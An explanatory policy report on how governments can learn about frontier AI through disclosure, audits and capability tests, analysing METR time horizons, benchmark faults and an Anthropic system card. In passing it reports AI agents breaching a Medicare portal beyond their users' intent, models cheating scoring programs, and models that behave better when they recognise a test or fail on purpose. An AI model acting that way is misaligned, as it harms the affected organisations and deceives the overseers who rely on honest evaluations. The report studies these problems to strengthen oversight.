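# Mandatory disclosure and third-party audits of AI systems as tools for international monitoring

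## What are disclosure, auditing and horizon scanning?

Mandatory disclosure and third-party audits are two ways for governments to learn what advanced AI models can do and how well their developers control them. Disclosure rules require developers to report what they know, while audits bring in someone from outside the company to check. Governments want this information early enough to prepare, mainly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. By early December 2026, the first laws requiring audits had been enacted, but most of the audit duties had not begun, so governments still relied largely on what developers chose to measure and report.

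A developer knows far more about its AI models than outsiders do, including how much computing power went into them, which tests they passed or failed, and which models it has trained but not released. When OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how the training data was assembled. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, accepts that companies can have good reasons for such secrecy, but points out that it leaves them to decide what governments get to know.

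The problem is worse across borders, because a government may depend on a foreign company to tell it about an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs in which a model carries out many steps by itself) broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September, from an email that OpenAI sent to the agency running Medicare. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have found the breach without that email, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

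### Six terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability evaluation | A structured test of what a model can do | Testers give a model a program with a known security flaw and record whether it finds the flaw |
| Self-audit | A developer's own assessment of its models, safeguards and compliance | A company's safety team checks a new model's safeguards against the company's published plan |
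| Disclosure | Passing information about a model to a government or the public, by choice or by legal duty | A developer tells a regulator how much computing power a model's training took |
| Third-party audit | An assessment, by a body outside the developer, of its claims, models or practices against a stated standard | An outside firm reads the safety team's test logs, interviews staff and reports whether the company followed its plan |
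| Verification | Checking a claim with evidence that does not rest on the word of the party making it | An inspector compares the developer's figure for computing power with a cloud provider's usage records |
| Horizon scanning | The systematic search for early signs of developments that policy may have to meet | Officials notice rapid progress in AI for attacking software and bring forward money for cyber-defence |

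People often use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for frontier AI audits, distinguishes them. It defines verification as confirming one specific claim, and evaluation as measuring the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit includes both and requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information. By this definition, a researcher who probes a chatbot through its public website is evaluating it but not auditing it.

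The case for outside auditors starts from the weaknesses of self-audits. A developer's staff may not foresee how a model will cause harm once other people use it, and release deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Publishing the results doesn't fix either problem, because readers cannot see the exact test conditions or tell whether the company softened or left out a bad finding. An auditor with access can do so up to a point, but in the less demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues judge the two most demanding levels to be out of reach for now. At the higher of these, an auditor could rule out serious deception. A government therefore cannot tell from the word "audit" alone how much verification took place.

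### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

Governments could also do some of the measuring themselves. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) set out an early and detailed plan for this. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Governments already monitored inflation and road traffic this way, but for AI they tended to convene experts as the need arose, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard.

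Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both the AI systems already in use and the research that would lead to new ones. Their example of a system in use was face recognition. In 2018 a project named Gender Shades tested commercial products and found that they performed better for some genders and skin types than for others. The next year NIST, the American standards institute, evaluated more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Both projects tested systems at a single point in time. Developers keep updating their products, so Whittlestone and Clark proposed testing them continuously.

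Officials would follow research by counting papers, tracking scores on benchmarks (standard tests that let researchers compare systems), and watching inputs such as money, data and computing power, which sometimes give earlier warning than test scores. They could also study a single field in depth, such as AI that attacks or defends software without human help. This is harder in some fields, such as robotics, because robots are expensive to test and physical conditions vary so much between laboratories that results are hard to compare.

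The intended uses included helping governments check whether products obeyed regulations, rank them publicly on fairness so that companies would compete on it, and set impact assessment standards that industry would otherwise write for itself. Governments could also compare countries' research strengths, direct funding, and build early warning systems. Only the early warning systems and part of the country comparison bear on dangerous models abroad, and most of the paper concerns ordinary domestic policy.

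Whittlestone and Clark suggested beginning with small pilots, among them:

- a survey of whom AI datasets represent and whom they leave out
- competitions to find weaknesses in widely used computer vision systems
- a national record of harms from AI
- counts of the AI systems in use in each sector
- a map of who controls the talent, data and computing power.

Each pilot was meant to address a question that some part of government already had. Whittlestone and Clark thought an obvious way to fail would be for a government to fund a "measurement body" that had no connection to decision-makers and produced information they could not use.

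A footnote limits the scheme to what an ordinary customer could see, so governments would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This limit mattered little while developers published much of their work. Two years later, Whittlestone went beyond it in a paper with Mulani, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023). They observed that public information about large models was growing scarcer, and proposed that developers send the British government "training run reports". Each report would list every evaluation the developer had run and its results, the computing power used, and the type and location of the chips. Developers would send fuller versions as the work went on, if possible starting a month before training and including one a month before release. A manager and two experts could run this reporting scheme.

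Although the scheme was voluntary, Mulani and Whittlestone worried that it might discourage companies from running tests that could reveal risks. They added that compulsory sharing may reduce the amount and quality of the information companies share. This is a serious objection to mandatory disclosure. A law can partly address it by requiring the tests as well as the reports, though a developer can still run a required test half-heartedly.

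### Lessons from other sectors

The Ada Lovelace Institute built on the 2021 proposal by looking at how governments monitor other things. Inflation statistics reduce thousands of prices to a single estimate that ministers and the public can act on, and COVID-19 dashboards informed public health decisions in a similar way. The institute concluded that governments can turn complex data into usable evidence if they fund the work. AI is harder to measure than inflation, though. A statistics office can collect prices itself, and everyone agrees on what a price is, but there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and usually only the developer has the full set of measurements.

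Rules that make organisations report their own failures are a closer parallel. European data protection law gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach. Many countries require workplace injuries to be reported to a national system, and supplement those reports with surveys of households and employers. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, pools the figures so that countries can compare them. Governments could pool reports of AI incidents in the same way, but the reports would have the same known faults. Organisations under-report when they fear penalties or bad publicity, and changes in reporting standards make trends hard to follow. The household surveys are worth copying because they provide data that does not come from employers.

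The institute also found costs and gaps in other tools. Regulatory sandboxes let companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, so officials see systems before they reach the market. But almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed by a United Nations working group on financial technology had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. Protecting whistleblowers can bring out what a company hides, if somebody comes forward. British financial regulators said in 2014 that they knew of no evidence that paying whistleblowers brought in more or better disclosures.

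The institute notes that a government can compel information that no private researcher could get, but its powers mostly stop at its own borders, and companies outside Britain develop many frontier capabilities. The British government proposed a central horizon-scanning function in March 2023 but did not expect to set it up for more than a year. The institute urged the government to start at once with pilots: a national record of AI harms, regular figures on the use of computing power, and a request that developers say when they plan a large training run.

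### One model from test to policymaker

A hypothetical case shows how disclosure, auditing and horizon scanning connect. A developer in one country finishes training a model called Heron. The safety team gives Heron 100 programs with known security flaws, and it exploits 40 of them. The company's safety framework, its published plan for handling severe risks, requires stronger safeguards at a capability threshold of 60. Heron is below the threshold, so the company goes ahead with ordinary safeguards.

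The score of 40 may be too low. Testers have to use tools, prompts and extra training to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable models, describes how users keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after release, for example by asking it to reason step by step. With better tools, Heron might have exploited 70. A score can also be too high if the test programs were in the training data.

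The developer then reports the result to its regulator and in a system card, the document it publishes with the model to describe tests, risks and safeguards. The danger is that the developer leaves out important facts. It might report the 40 but omit a later trial with a higher score, or the fact that Heron had almost no tools during the test. If the developer uses Heron only internally, it may publish nothing.

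Next, an auditor asks for the logs and repeats part of the test. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. An auditor who sees only selected material can confirm only that material. The finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If the company gives Heron new hacking tools the following month, the audit no longer describes the current system.

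The home government now compares Heron with other developers' models. It cannot do this if each company used its own test, because a result of 40 flaws out of 100 in one set is hard to compare with 25 out of 50 in another. The work is also wasted if nobody in the ministry can interpret the scores, or if the people who can have no way to inform a minister.

In the last step, the home government tells other governments. It may leave out details they need to check the warning, because those details are trade secrets or would help an attacker. The warning may also be delayed after it reaches another government. After the Medicare breach, Kwon said OpenAI had learned to use all the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear what is happening. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and text messages to report delays in Canberra too.

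Even if each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, a true warning would reach a foreign government only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). The 90% figure is illustrative, and in practice the steps are not independent, since a company that wants to hide a result can run a weak test, write a thin report and restrict the auditor. Governments therefore have reason to want some evidence that bypasses the developer, such as their own tests of the released product or reports from legally protected employees.

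### Monitoring and licensing

Everything in Heron's story is monitoring, which gives governments information. Licensing would let a government decide whether the developer may train or release Heron. *Frontier AI Regulation* treats the two separately. It lists voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to give regulators visibility, and suggests that governments could consider increasing that visibility immediately. It reserves licences for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It is cautious partly because premature rules could entrench a poor understanding of the technology.

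A government can monitor AI systems without licensing them. Licensing is hard to do without monitoring, because an official deciding on a licence has to know what the model can do. Industries that need government permission, such as aviation and drug manufacturing, usually have to report regularly as well. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Such a requirement would not by itself let any agency stop a model's release.

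Some advocates of monitoring want it mainly as preparation for stronger measures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, calls at a minimum for compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, and for governments to track progress in other countries. The reports must arrive before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous model and before AI systems can automate AI research. The paper concedes that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities, so a government could receive every report on time and still not know from the scores when to act.

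## What can capability tests tell a government, and how can they mislead?

Without an agreed unit for AI abilities, a government cannot easily follow progress from one benchmark to the next. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a test released in early 2025 with difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best score was 13.4% at first, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. The exam is harder than MMLU, an older test on which the leading models are already close to the maximum, but it is hard to say how much harder.

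METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Philip Fox's guide for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the measure as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI capabilities and risks.

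### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more.

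Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. The original study used about eight runs per task, according to *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Staff also look for runs in which the model cheated. Because testers limit the length of a run by tokens, which are small pieces of text, staff check that the model had enough of them. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

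METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes it, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/2. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

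METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. A curve through 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% has a β of about 0.69, and the formula simplifies to 16/(16 + t). It predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks, 20% of 64-hour tasks and 9% of 160-hour tasks.

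The 20% horizon (64 hours) is four times the 50% horizon (16 hours), and the 80% horizon (4 hours) is a quarter of it. The formula produces this symmetry, and the model's actual results need not follow it. METR (2026) acknowledges that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon. If a model improves on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is just as good at short tasks as before. If a government wrote an 80% horizon into a rule, a model could therefore drop below the limit because it had improved on very long tasks.

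### What a 50% horizon means

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

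Some critics think that a 50% success rate is too low a bar. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that a model that succeeds half the time is very useful when a person checks its output but disastrous when the output goes directly to a customer. It puts the success rate needed for unsupervised commercial use between 95% and 99.9%. METR does not publish horizons at 99% because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

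For dangerous uses the objection is weaker, because an attacker can often discard the failures and try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks, which suggests that repetition helps less than that. A government would learn more from which tasks a model can sometimes complete than from its average score.

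The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours to finish a two-hour task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in that time, so a person who already knew the project might also finish sooner.

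The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends there but quite different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An official worried about biological weapons therefore cannot judge that danger from a model's horizon on software tasks.

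Horizons can still support narrower judgements. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR used this estimate as part of its case that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 with respect to two dangers, automating AI research and copying itself beyond human control. The interval is wide, but even its upper end is less than six hours. An imprecise estimate can still show whether a model is above or below a threshold if the whole interval lies on one side of it.

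### The latest values and a forecast

As models have improved, METR's intervals have widened. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the same time, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, because the suite has too few long tasks to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

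METR published a new set of measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The lengths given for the added tasks are estimates.

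METR's chart is also incomplete. In August 2026 it still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a full record of the most capable models.

Suppose a government uses the Mythos Preview result to forecast when a model will reach a 50% horizon of 160 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. If Mythos Preview's horizon is h hours and horizons double every four months, the forecast date is 4 × log₂(160/h) months after March 2026, when METR evaluated the model.

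| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.5 hours (lower end) | 4.2 | 17 | August 2027 |
| 16 hours | 3.3 | 13 | April 2027 |
| 55 hours (upper end) | 1.5 | 6 | September 2026 |

The uncertainty in this one measurement moves the date by 11 months, and the earliest date has already passed. If the earliest date is correct, a government that needed a year to prepare would have had to start before METR made the measurement.

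Early in 2026, a METR staff member similarly forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon on METR's kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. This is plausible, since the calculation above gives 40 to 260 hours for December. The staff member also doubted that METR's evaluation team could create tasks long enough to check the forecast.

The doubling time is uncertain too. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Using the new suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Going from 16 hours to 160 would take 23 months at the slower rate and less than 10 months at the faster one.

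*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of growth if horizons double every four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

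Doubling a model's time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to the whole period combines the easy doublings with the hard ones.

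There is also evidence in the other direction. If AI speeds up AI research, doubling times should shorten, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate will predict new capabilities too late. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Naam points to work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,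 so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement.

### From test tasks to real work

Developers have begun to publish AI agents' success rates on their own staff's work, which is less tidy than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

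Naam takes such figures as proof that the METR chart misleads. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI manages real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from METR's chart and a general capability index are 41 and 33 times as long.

The size of the gap depends on the success rate used. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two October figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour, close to Naam's number, and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That 50% horizon is about a seventh of Mythos Preview's 16 hours, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 33 times. Some of the gap may come from whom METR times, because an expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than the generally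 skilled programmers it uses.

Other tests of real work also indicate that benchmark scores overstate models' abilities. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capability index. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

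A likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics. Progress there may not carry over to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to appear. This offers little reassurance to a government worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

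### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a test that is closer to a real harm. It built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) where a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The model must combine different skills and use what it learns in one step to carry out later ones. In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In an earlier paper, it had estimated 14 hours for an expert.

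Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Later that month the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

These counts are too small to rank the two models that completed the attack. With three successes in ten attempts, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so two successes in ten would be unsurprising for the same model. The important result for a government is that two developers' models could now complete the attack, when none could a few months earlier.

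The average number of steps completed is harder to interpret because some steps take much longer than others. In the institute's earlier paper, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps represented only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of expert work.

The range is also easier to attack than a well-protected network, because it has no active defenders and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding is more useful to a cyber-defence agency than a time horizon, because it shows which organisations should worry first.

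### Cheating and scoring rules

A model can pass a test without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Testers then have to decide how to count the attempt. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An intermediate approach gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

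The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. With a four-month doubling time, that gap equals about 18 months of progress, so the scoring rule matters more here than the whole statistical interval for Mythos Preview. Neither extreme is obviously correct. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

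Cheating can also be evidence of a dangerous skill, because a model that finds and exploits a weakness in a scoring program has done something similar to what an attacker does. A regulator should therefore ask for the results under each scoring rule and the number of attempts in which the model cheated.

### Test set-up

The software around a model can affect its test score as much as the model itself. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires models to work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (another word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

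Both scores are valid. Officials can use the 99.9% to judge what a well-equipped user could achieve, but they need the 62.7% to compare Astra with another company's model, because the foundation uses the standard harness for every developer. If a developer reports only one number, a foreign government may mistake a change of harness for a sudden jump in ability, or overlook a real jump.

Developers often improve a model and the software around it (the harness) at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to a test result. OpenAI announced that Astra completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product, but OpenAI had also updated the harness, so the figure reflects both improvements.

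### Faulty tasks

Some capability tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, once a leading measure of coding ability, gives a model 500 reported faults from real software projects to fix, and a program checks each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions.

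That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that repaired every problem correctly could still lose up to 16 percentage points. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which could inflate their scores by letting them rely partly on memory. The two errors do not cancel out predictably, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

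Even careful revisions to a test can change the results for the same model. When METR moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, it re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals. But GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A rule that sets a capability threshold in hours would also have to specify the version of the test. Otherwise, a model could cross the threshold because the testers had changed their tasks.

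### Weak elicitation

In the Heron example, poor tools may have hidden part of the model's ability. Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping it too early. On The Last Ones, the UK institute found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and it saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. An attacker could do the same by paying for the extra computing power, without any special skill.

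A test score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. Success shows that the model has the ability, at least under those conditions, but failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. This matters most when a developer reports that a model is below a capability threshold, because that conclusion depends on failures. A score can also exceed the model's real ability if the model cheated or remembered the answers.

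Regulators can reduce the problem by asking how hard the testers tried. Useful details include the results of every run, the token limit, the number of attempts per task, the tools available, and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. If they were, the reported score probably understates what the model could do with more tokens or attempts.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also mislead because some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. This is a greater problem for tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its users, than for tests of skill, because a model can behave well whenever it detects a test. A model could also hide a skill by failing on purpose.

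In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI to train models to avoid covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. After the training, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. Part of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour.

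A government given only the 0.4% figure could not tell how much of the improvement would persist outside testing. Repeating the test would not help if the model recognised it each time. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, including inside the company, would be better evidence, though the developer usually holds those records too.

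## What does a developer's own audit report, and what does it leave out?

A developer usually publishes the results of its self-audit in a system card. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it released the model. On many tests, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two, they are configurations of what was then the company's most capable model, and Fable has extra safeguards so that anyone can use it.

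A system card covers one model. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models at a given date and argue how high the overall risk is. Each new card explains whether the new model changes the conclusions of the latest Risk Report.

### The threats Anthropic assessed

The card's executive summary gives a judgement on each main threat. Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, and a jailbreak is a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

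| Threat | Evidence | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A set of tests, compared with the results for Mythos 5.1 | Treated as able to help make known weapons (CB-1), but not new ones (CB-2) |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Anthropic's measures of its own pace of development, and outside tests | No sustained doubling of the pace because of AI |
| Misalignment | Alignment tests and the August Risk Report | Risk of catastrophic harm is "low" |
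| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's own tests of skill and of resistance to jailbreaks | Equal to or better than Mythos 5.1, with no sign of novel offensive abilities |
| Covert influence campaigns | A simulated campaign, run by a version with reduced safety training | More capable than Opus 5, slightly less than Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Opus 5, defines the two weapons thresholds by what people could do with a model's help. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

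Nobody can test directly whether a model crosses the CB-1 or CB-2 threshold, so Anthropic uses proxy tasks. For CB-2, it had Opus 5 design RNA sequences and predict whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package their genetic material. Staff must then judge what the scores imply about a weapons programme. Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and applies the matching safeguards as a precaution. A government should therefore not read "treated as CB-1" as a measurement of what the model can do, because the phrase describes a decision about safeguards.

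The case that Opus 5.5 does not reach the CB-2 threshold rests largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had already decided that certain weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. This is a reasonable way to save effort when models come out every few weeks, but small differences can add up over successive comparisons. The thresholds themselves can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) recorded changes to those for novel weapons and automated AI research since the previous report. An official who sees "not reached" in two successive cards has to check that both refer to the same threshold.

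On AI research, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures do not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This is compatible with METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at the company, because METR attributed most, but not all, of it to AI. However, the company may have been close to its threshold, and readers could not tell this from a statement that there was no sustained doubling. An estimate of the acceleration with an uncertainty interval would have been a more useful warning.

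The judgement on misalignment has no figure either. Anthropic assessed the risk as "very low" in July and as "low" by September. The August Risk Report supports the overall judgement with a chain of claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% would put the remaining risk from this source at 5% × 40%, or 2%. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 75%, which also fits the wording, would put it at 0.25%, an eighth as much.

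Anthropic does publish unflattering results. The opening summary of its launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the best score of any model on Anthropic's automated test of behaviour and adds that the company's alignment testing has limits. The system card reports that, in tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it also did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations.

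The cards are most useful when read in sequence. In July, Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. Two months later, a cheaper model in the same line equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card. Such comparisons could show a government how quickly a dangerous skill moves from a developer's strongest model to its ordinary ones, even if the government doubted the individual scores.

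### What outsiders checked

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that evaluated Opus 5.5 before release.

In its summary of that work, METR (2026) says it had ten working days of access through an API, the connection software developers use to send requests to a model. METR used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

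In its executive summary, Anthropic calls the outside findings consistent with its own judgement on AI research. METR is more cautious, noting that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold and did not assess the model's alignment. Someone who read only the executive summary could easily mistake METR's work for a check on Anthropic's threshold decision.

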